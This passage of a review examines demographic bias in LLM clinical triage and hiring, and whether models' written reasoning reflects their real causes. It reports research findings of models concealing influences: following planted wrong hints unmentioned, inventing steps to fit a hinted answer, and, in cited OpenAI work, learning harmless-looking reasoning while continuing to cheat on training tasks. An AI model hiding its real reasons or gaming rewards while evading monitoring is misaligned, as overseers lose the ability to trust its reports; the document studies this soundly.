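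In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on ten open models, using records of 352 children's emergency visits. They added one fact at a time, such as a lack of insurance or a crowded department. They listed these kinds of facts in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them, but Qwen2.5-7B still changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons. Larger models and models with medical training were not consistently more stable.

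Further training worked better. Aljohani and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on about 117,000 triage cases with the levels nurses assigned, and the rate of changed ratings fell to 5.3%. But the model may also have learned the nurses' biases, which a test of added facts could miss. Some of the changes may be a reaction to any added text, since the original notes had no extra line.

### When does a model need to know sex or age?

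Hiding a patient's age or sex can make triage less safe. A heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn and worrying in a resting adult. A model may miss an ectopic pregnancy if its input leaves out that the patient is a 30-year-old woman. Even some of the facts that Aljohani and colleagues told their models to ignore could matter, such as a recent hospital stay for a related complaint.

Race is harder to handle because it is often linked to other clinical facts. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, point out that some conditions, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, are more common among Black patients. A model forced to give every racial group the same rate of positive answers might ignore real signs of illness. They argue for removing race only where it is irrelevant to the task.

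Young and Matthews describe an approach that keeps the patient's sex in the notes. Software submits each case twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and combines the answers. For Ellen Marsh, the 58-year-old with chest pressure, the model would rate her notes and otherwise identical notes for a man, Alan. If the model answered consistently and the software always used the more urgent level, both patients would get the same result.

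This approach would increase over-triage. With DeepSeek's flip rate of 12%, about 8% of women and 4% of men in the Boston test would move to a more urgent level. The approach also makes no sense for complaints such as possible ectopic pregnancy, where changing the patient's sex changes the medical problem.

### Does it help to tell a model to be fair?

Prompts are the easiest remedy to try because they require no access to the model's internals. Young and Matthews tried one prompt that told the model to use only clinical signs and ignore demographics, and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

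| Model | Flip rate: plain prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Agreement with nurses: plain prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 57.5% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 46.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
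| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.02 |

The fairness instruction helped Gemini, whose ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 1.34 to 1.10 without loss of agreement. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano became less stable and more biased. Its flips were almost evenly split between women and men before the instruction, but afterwards men fared worse in a net 42 pairs per 1,000, a bias about as large as DeepSeek's original one against women.

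Young and Matthews suggest that a fairness instruction can draw a model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore. They also instructed the model to ignore age, which may explain some of the lost agreement.

Fairness instructions can also fail when the task becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, and one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple test, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt also described the employer, Meta, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates.

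The gap may have been smaller in the simple test partly because that test was too easy to pass. The four open models in the study accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in it, which left little room for a gap between groups. With the more realistic prompt, they accepted 40% to 83%. Meta's statements about diversity don't seem to explain the gap, which was similar after the researchers deleted them.

### Why did reasoning help in hiring but not in triage?

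Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with nurses in all five triage models and raised the flip rate in four. Bias increased too, at least in DeepSeek, where the net number of pairs in which the woman fared worse rose from 44 to 86 per 1,000. In the hiring test, by contrast, the racial gap disappeared when the three leading models had to explain their decision first. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

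The hiring prompt asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before a yes or no, while the triage prompt asked the model to assess the complaint, the vital signs and the resources needed before choosing one of five levels. Young and Matthews think these triage steps made the models treat each risk factor as a reason for more urgency.

The tests also measured bias differently. The hiring test compared the average interview rates of two groups. Random changes in decisions hardly affect those averages, but they do raise a flip rate. Such changes could explain much of the rise in flips, but not DeepSeek's stronger bias against women.

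Gemini's result may also be partly a technical error. With step-by-step reasoning, 93% of its ratings were level 1, compared with 1.6% under the plain prompt. The prompt contained a numbered list of steps, and the researchers capped the length of every answer. If an answer was cut off before it gave a triage level, software looking for the level could have picked up the "1" of the first step. The researchers counted only five unreadable answers in the whole study, but that count would not include answers the software had misread.

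A third test also suggests caution about step-by-step reasoning in medicine. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked a small Llama model whether hospital discharge summaries showed that the patient had a particular disease. Reasoning step by step corrected 35.7% of the model's wrong answers but made 47.5% of its right ones wrong. Neither this model nor the five triage models were specially trained to reason, as many current models are, so newer models may do better.

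### Changing the model from inside

A developer can try to remove race and sex from a model's calculations instead of asking the model to ignore them. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. If the points for white and Black candidates tend to lie in different places, the line between the two groups' average points gives a direction that encodes race.

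Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised this direction at every layer in four steps:

1. They ran short invented texts about white and Black candidates through the model and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the race direction, **u**.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along **u** and took the midpoint, *b*.
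4. For every new activation **v**, they moved its position along **u** to the midpoint and left everything else alone.

The last step is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

where **v**·**u** is the position of **v** along the direction. Suppose there are only two dimensions, **u** is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 1 and 3 along it, so *b* is 2. A new activation of (5, 1) has the position 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8, which is 1.8 too far. Subtracting 1.8 × **u** gives (3.92, −0.44), whose position is exactly 2. The researchers repeated the process for sex. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero had left some models unable to give valid answers.

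The method worked on real résumés, even though the directions came from invented texts. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points when the prompt included the description of Meta. After the edit, the gaps in all four open models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

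| Model | Score on a general knowledge exam, before | After | Candidates accepted in the realistic test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap they found for any combination of model, prompt and instruction was about 15 points. Closing a gap of that size by moving one group to the other's rate would change the overall average by only 7.5 points, not the 13.5 seen for Gemma-3 12B. The edit must also have changed how strict the model was. In triage, such a change could alter how many emergencies the model misses, so a hospital would have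 to reset the threshold for urgent care.

The method also requires access to the model's activations. A hospital that rents a closed model through an online service would depend on the supplier to make the edit.

### Does internal editing work on medical notes?

The results in medicine are weaker. Ahsan and Wallace applied a sparse autoencoder to two small Gemma models. This tool breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. One feature responded to the words "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine and prison.

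Switching that feature off helped with a simple task. When the smaller model wrote fictional cases of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. Switching off race-related features made almost no difference on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes or deciding whether to give pain relief. A plain instruction reduced the racial gap in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

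Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes, so it is hard to remove race without damaging those concepts. The editing methods also differed. Karvonen and Marks changed every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace mostly changed one. Editing five layers didn't help either.

Sakib and colleagues tried to correct decisions without first identifying the cause of the bias. In their test, changing one gender word in the prompt altered the model's answers least often for gout (9.7%) and most often for high blood pressure (53.5%). The clinical note stayed the same, so the new word may sometimes have contradicted it, which could have exaggerated the effect.

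The method measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at an early layer and at the last one. If the preference stays on the same side and grows clearly stronger, the method pushes the answer further in that direction. If an early preference for "yes" hardly grows, the method pushes the answer towards "no". In all other cases, including when the preference switches sides, it does not change the answer.

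The method corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of right answers wrong. The share of answers that changed with the gender word, which was irrelevant, fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, but the model is still far from fair. The share fell more for high blood pressure, from 53.5% to 38.0%, while results got worse for two of the 16 diseases.

### Fair answers can hide a bias

Some models seem fair because they refuse to compare groups. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about which of two groups is more likely to commit a crime, and a model declines to answer 98 of them but names the same group in the other two. A score that counts refusals as fair will be 98%, even though both its answers went against one group.

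Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *Silenced Biases* and found group preferences behind such refusals in every model family. When they suppressed one Llama model's refusals and had it choose the politics of a student admitted to a prestigious university, it picked "liberal" far more often than an even split would predict. These questions force a choice where no good answer exists, so they don't show how a model would treat a real applicant. But a triage model has to assign each patient a level, so its refusals elsewhere are poor evidence that it will treat patients equally.

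Equal decisions don't prove that the bias has gone. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft that gives their personal views, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models approved Black and white applicants at similar rates, but their activations still differed by race. Artificially amplifying that difference could reverse decisions, mainly in one direction for each model, and the direction in Gemma was the opposite of that in Qwen. Normal use wouldn't amplify the difference in this way, so the result is evidence of a weakness rather than of actual discrimination, but it suggests that a model could lose its apparent fairness after further training.

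### How large a test does a hospital need?

A hospital can't rely on another hospital's results, because the same remedy can help one model and harm another. It would have to test its own model, prompt and type of notes, both before and after applying a remedy. The number of pairs it needs depends on the flip rate *f* and the smallest net difference *d* it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

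*n* = 7.84 × *f*/*d*²

Detecting DeepSeek's original tilt, with a flip rate of 12% and a net difference of 4.4%, would take about 490 pairs. Gemini's smaller tilt would take about 3,200. Nemotron's would take more than 10,000 because its frequent flips add a lot of noise. A hospital would also need a separate sample for chest pain, where the tilt against women was strongest, and new tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

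## Are a model's stated reasons the real ones?

A model's stated reasons are sometimes the real ones, but nobody can tell from the text alone. In tests on loans, job applications and medical exam questions, adding a single detail changed models' answers, and their written reasoning often didn't mention that detail. Other tests suggest that most of the reasons models cite make no difference to the answer. Those tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because a patient's notes often contain several good reasons for the same decision, and removing one may not change the answer.

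### Why a convincing reason may not be the cause

A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting one piece of text after another. No step in this process identifies what caused the answer and copies it into the explanation. The model has also learned from many human explanations, so it can produce a plausible clinical reason for almost any triage level, including a wrong one.

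A reason that the model writes after its answer can't have caused the answer. A reason written before the answer can influence it, because the model computes the answer from all the text that precedes it. But that text also includes everything in the prompt, so the word "woman" in Ellen Marsh's notes can influence the answer too.

A model's computation is spread over billions of numbers, with many calculations running in parallel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written argument can capture at most one of these calculations. They describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model looked up roughly what numbers near 36 and 60 add up to and combined this with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught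 in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

A model's explanation can omit a detail that affected its answer or cite one that didn't. Researchers test for omissions by adding a detail that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test whether a cited detail mattered by removing it and checking whether the answer changes.

### The 2023 experiment

Concern about omissions goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by examples with the options arranged so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead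 argued in detail for the wrong answers.

Newer models, trained to reason at length, also fail to mention some of what influences their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestion influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that such tests can overstate the problem.

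Many researchers rely on models' written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on such reasoning, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning didn't reflect the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI (40%).

### Finding the reasons a model leaves out

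Turpin's team chose the hidden influence themselves. A hospital or a bank has a harder problem, because it doesn't know in advance which details affect its model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalized biases, meaning features that change a model's decisions but that its written reasoning doesn't cite. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, as follows:

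1. OpenAI's o3 model read 30 applications for each task and suggested features that might affect the decision.
2. Software wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reversed it. Another model discarded 42% of the suggested features, mostly because the two versions differed in other ways as well.
3. The tested model reasoned about each version and answered yes or no.
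4. The researchers took the pairs in which the decision flipped and counted how many flips went each way.
5. A further model checked whether the reasoning in those pairs cited the feature as a justification. If it did so in at most 30% of them, the feature counted as unverbalized.

The fourth step works because a feature with no effect should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. If *a* flips favour the version with the feature and *b* flips go against it, the test statistic is

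*z* = (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*)

A value of about 2 would normally count as significant. The researchers tested between 30 and 190 features per model, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of features. A value therefore had to be much higher than 2 to count as significant.

In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications from a "Miguel Garcia" that differed only in one sentence about his religion. It rejected one and approved the other, citing religion in neither response. In the rejection, it treated Garcia's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, but in the approval it treated the same ratio as outweighed by his creditworthiness. If a lender copied the reasoning from the rejection into a refusal letter, the reason would sound specific, even though it had not stopped the model from approving an application with the same finances.

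Across all the loan applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The table shows this result and four others. The last column gives the surplus of flips in the favoured direction as a share of all flips, estimated from the effect sizes, numbers of pairs and significance levels that Arcuschin and colleagues report.

| Feature the model favoured | Model and task | Extra approvals | Flips in which the reasoning cited it | Surplus flips (estimated) |
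|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 points | 12.4% | 26% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, university | 4.3 points | 10.9% | 27% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% | 51% |
| Spanish language skills | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% | 53% |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% | 60% |

The surplus matters because the models sampled their answers with some randomness and assessed each version only once, so some decisions would have flipped by chance. For religion, roughly 220 flips favoured the minority applicant and 130 went the other way, and only the surplus of about 90 has to come from religion. Garcia's pair may therefore have flipped by chance, in which case the model's explanation was accurate without mentioning religion.

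This also shows a weakness in the 30% rule. If Claude's reasoning had cited religion in every flip that religion caused and in no others, it could have cited religion in as few as 26% of all flips, and the rule would have counted it as hiding religion's influence. The actual figure was 12.4%, about half that, so the omission is probably real but smaller than it first appears.

The result for ethnicity is much more convincing. At least 60% of those flips came from the applicant's stated ethnicity, and the reasoning mentioned it in 1.7%. In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. The reasoning treated his income as a possible sign of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, and as "a strong income level" when it described him as African American.

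Most of the effects were small. The researchers detected 52 unverbalized biases, which ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. All the detected gender biases favoured women and all those on race or ethnicity favoured minorities, in line with the hiring results described earlier. The search also found biases that an audit of race and sex would miss. For example, both Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

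The models differed widely in how often they mentioned a feature. One feature related to race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's reasoning sometimes dismissed such details as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the test counts a dismissal as a mention, so a model can pass even when its reasoning denies a real influence. The test measures whether the reasoning mentions a feature, which is easier to check than whether the reasoning is accurate.

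To test the search, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants, either openly or secretly. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and never labelled an open one as secret, but it can find only features that another model suggests.

### Wrong hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. They gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it.

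| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint in about 80% of cases, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. The counts of mentions may be slightly low, because software searched for set phrases and the models' explanations were limited to two to four sentences.

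A line that announces the correct answer is close to an instruction, so it is not very surprising that the models followed it. Weaker suggestions may have less effect. In the test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, a friend's reassuring remark had no significant effect on responses to clear emergencies. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent to such a hint is probably a colleague's provisional diagnosis. If somebody had already written "indigestion" in Ellen Marsh's notes, a model might adopt that diagnosis and justify it with her normal vital signs, which would look to the nurse like an independent second opinion.

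Afolabi and colleagues also repeated Turpin's experiment, using three example questions whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. This bias seems to have faded in newer models, at least on questions like these, but they still tend to leave influences out of their explanations.

### What happens when a stated reason is removed?

Afolabi and colleagues then tested whether models give reasons that their answers don't depend on. Each model answered the same 100 questions in up to five steps, and for each step it copied out the words in the question that it listed as the basis for that step. The researchers blacked out those words in the question, one step at a time, and asked again. They removed nothing from the reasoning itself. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

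The team's own figures don't support their further claim that removing these details helped more often than it harmed, which would suggest that the stated reasons had little influence on the answers. For ChatGPT-5, blacking out a detail corrected 31% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones. But only 8 answers had been wrong and 92 had been right, so harm was more common overall, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. A detail whose removal corrects an answer must also have influenced the wrong answer, so it was a real reason, though a bad one.

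*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and called it causally necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the concepts were causally necessary.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium during pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. When asked what further tests would show, GPT-4o-mini chose a low parathyroid hormone level, which would fit DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition.

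| Concept the model cited | Did removing it change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Abnormal physical features | No |
| Heart defects | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Low parathyroid function | Yes |

Removing three of the five concepts changed the answer, for a score of 60%. But DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function are the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the case as Bolla and colleagues print it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. If they deleted the answer option about parathyroid hormone, the model had to choose another answer. The two concepts that supposedly played no part include the small jaw and cleft palate, which are typical of DiGeorge syndrome. The heart defect may have been enough to point to the same diagnosis without them.

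Random variation is another problem. In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, which gives a rough idea of how often the answers change by chance.

| Model | Removing a cited concept changed the answer | Repeat runs that departed from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
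| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 8% |

For OpenBioLLM, removing a cited concept had about as much effect as asking the question again, assuming that both experiments sampled answers in the same way. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 21% of the time when the model had been right and 40% of the time when it had been wrong. They call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are often wrong on questions where their answers vary from one run to the next, and almost any edit to such a question can change the answer.

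### Why a real reason can fail the test

A removal test assumes that taking away a real reason changes the decision, which fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a model estimates Ellen Marsh's risk of a heart attack from three findings: pressure across the chest, nausea and unusual tiredness. The estimate would be 5% with none of them, and each finding triples the odds. With the cost ratio of 10 used earlier, the model recommends urgent care when the estimated risk is above about 9%.

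| Findings left in the notes | Estimated risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 59% | Urgent care |
| Any two | 32% | Urgent care |
| Any one | 14% | Urgent care |
| None | 5% | No urgent care |

Removing any one finding leaves the recommendation the same, so the explanation would score 0 out of 3. Yet each finding tripled the odds, so a faithful explanation would include all three. Scores are lowest for the cases with the most evidence, which are often the clearest emergencies.

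The printed example from Afolabi and colleagues has the same flaw in a simpler form. They blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in the case of a six-month-old boy but left in the next sentence, which mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. Both teams acknowledge some of these limits. Afolabi and colleagues recommend removing several steps at once, and Bolla and colleagues concede that redundant clues can distort their score.

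The figures of 10% and 23% are therefore poor estimates of how many stated reasons are real. A better test would measure the change in the model's probability, which in Marsh's case falls from 59% to 32% when one finding is removed. It would also remove details that the model did not cite. If removing those changed the answer as often as removing the cited ones did, a nurse could not learn from the explanation which details had mattered.

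There is little medical evidence of any kind. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found faithfulness the weakest area in their review. They identified one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed the stated reasons. Exam questions are also written so that a few planted clues lead to one answer. Neither removal test asked for a triage level.

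### Other ways to find the reasons

Feature attribution calculates how much each part of the input affected the output, without relying on the model's stated reasons. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that holds only for cases close to the original. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

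The Marsh example shows how Shapley values deal with redundancy. Her estimated risk starts at 5%. The first finding adds 9 percentage points, the second adds 18 and the third adds 27, whichever order they come in. Averaged over all orders, each finding accounts for a third of the total rise, or about 18 points. A test that removes one finding at a time and checks only whether the recommendation changes would assign each finding zero influence.

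That calculation needs the model's answer to every combination of findings. Three findings make 8 versions of the notes, but 20 make more than a million, so in practice software tests only a sample of them. Some combinations may also read so oddly that the model's response to them means little.

Attribution shows how much a detail mattered, but not why. A high value for the word "woman" could mean that the model accounted for a possible ectopic pregnancy or that it gave less weight to women's reports of pain. Afolabi and colleagues note that people tend to read human-like reasoning into such results.

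Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object to explaining a complex model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be hard to understand. If it doesn't, its explanation is either wrong in places or of unknown accuracy. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes.

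Requiring an explanation to describe all of a model's computation is too strict a standard. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it gets the important causes right, even when it leaves out most of the computation. Researchers can measure how often such simplified explanations are wrong. It still makes sense for a hospital to check the outcomes of a triage tool's decisions, since the tool can give faithful reasons for bad ones.

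Researchers can also look inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented a step to fit. Researchers confirm such a cause by changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes, which requires the same access as the bias edits described earlier. These methods take a lot of computing power, the most detailed ones are hard to apply to the largest models, and even experts can struggle to interpret the results.

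The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One example of a readable model is a table that adds two points for chest pain, one for age over 50 and one for a fast heart rate. The table is both the computation and the explanation, so the two can't differ, and people can dispute a specific score, such as the two points for chest pain.

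Her argument is strongest where a few recorded facts settle most decisions, as with many loans. Triage is harder because much of the information is in free text, which a points table can't use. A hospital could have a language model extract the facts from the notes, then use a readable rule to assign the triage level. The model might still miss a symptom, but a nurse could check a short list of facts against the notes far more easily than she could audit an argument. Making the language model itself readable is further off. Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models with far fewer internal connections, which made their workings easier to trace, but such models would have to be impractically large to match the abilities of today's models.

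### Is written reasoning still worth reading?

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't give the model's real reason, because a person can check its claims. A nurse who read ChatGPT Health's explanation for discounting the asthma patient's carbon dioxide level would have grounds to reject its advice. But a reader can't detect an influence that the explanation leaves out, so a hospital needs a counterfactual test to find a bias like DeepSeek's against women with chest pain.

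Written reasoning is also more likely to reflect the real computation when a task is too hard to do without it, because the answer then depends on the written steps. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which the reasoning revealed that models were cheating on their training tasks. It is unclear how far this applies to triage, because a capable model can assign an urgency level to a short set of notes without writing any steps.

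A model that scores better when it writes out its reasoning may not be relying on what the words say. Pfau and colleagues found that some models could solve problems they had otherwise failed if they first produced meaningless filler, such as dots. The filler helped by letting the models do more computation before they answered.

Training can make reasoning more or less informative. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. But Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated biases in loan decisions in QwQ-32B as in a similar model without reasoning training. When Baker and colleagues penalised models for reasoning that revealed cheating, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and went on cheating. A developer who rewards a triage model for fair-sounding explanations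 could likewise hide its bias without removing it.

Two papers from October 2026 are more encouraging. Developers often train models to reason more briefly to save money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that after such training, the reasoning was usually a worse guide to how a model would answer related questions, but it still mentioned biasing factors about as often as before. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained models to write reasoning that gave more information about the answer to come, which made the models' behaviour easier to predict on three safety tests. The wider trend is in the other direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) both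 report that oversight through written reasoning is getting harder, partly because better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

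## Do explanations help people know when to rely on a model?

Explanations can help people decide when to rely on a language model, but mainly when readers can check them. In recent experiments, written explanations helped both radiologists and students taking a logic test, but they made members of the public more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis of a skin condition. People also ignore a lot of correct advice, so teaching them to be more sceptical solves only part of the problem. The best-supported aid is a warning about the individual case, though most of the evidence for it comes from one trial with 72 doctors.

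### Why more trust is not the goal

A person relies on a model appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice, whatever they think of the system. Suppose a triage tool advises a nurse about Ellen Marsh, the 58-year-old with pressure across her chest, who should be triaged at level 2.

| | Nurse follows the advice | Nurse rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends level 2 (right) | Marsh gets an urgent assessment | Under-reliance: Marsh waits although the tool was right |
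| Tool recommends level 3 (wrong) | Over-reliance: Marsh waits because the tool was wrong | Marsh gets an urgent assessment |

A nurse who trusts the tool more will follow more of its advice, both right and wrong. That helps Marsh if the tool recommends level 2 and harms her if it recommends level 3. Researchers have also collected trust ratings from military medics, but such ratings can't show whether more trust helps patients more often than it harms them.

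A little arithmetic shows what to measure instead. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* the share of right advice that the nurse follows, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the nurse replaces with the right answer. Then

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the nurse follows 90% of the right advice and corrects half of the wrong advice. Their combined accuracy is 82%, slightly better than the model's. If the nurse comes to trust the model more, and so follows 95% of the right advice but corrects only a quarter of the wrong advice, accuracy falls to 81%.

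The nurse and the model do better together than the model alone only if

*r* > *q* × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*)

To be more accurate than a model alone, a nurse who follows 90% of its right advice has to correct more than 15% of its errors if the model is right 60% of the time, more than 40% if it is right 80% of the time, and more than 90% if it is right 90% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, even correcting every error would not make up for the right advice the nurse rejects. Better models therefore make it harder for human checking to raise average accuracy. Checking may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy counts a missed heart attack the same as an unnecessary urgent rating.

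### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model tend to do worse, even if they know about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers gave half the doctors error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six cases for the rest.

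The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

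Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors missing out on good advice rather than being swayed by bad advice. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

The advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a hospital should accept. If an error causes a loss of 28 points and the model makes one in every ten cases, the average loss is only about 3 points. But people may check less carefully when errors are rare. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish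 the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

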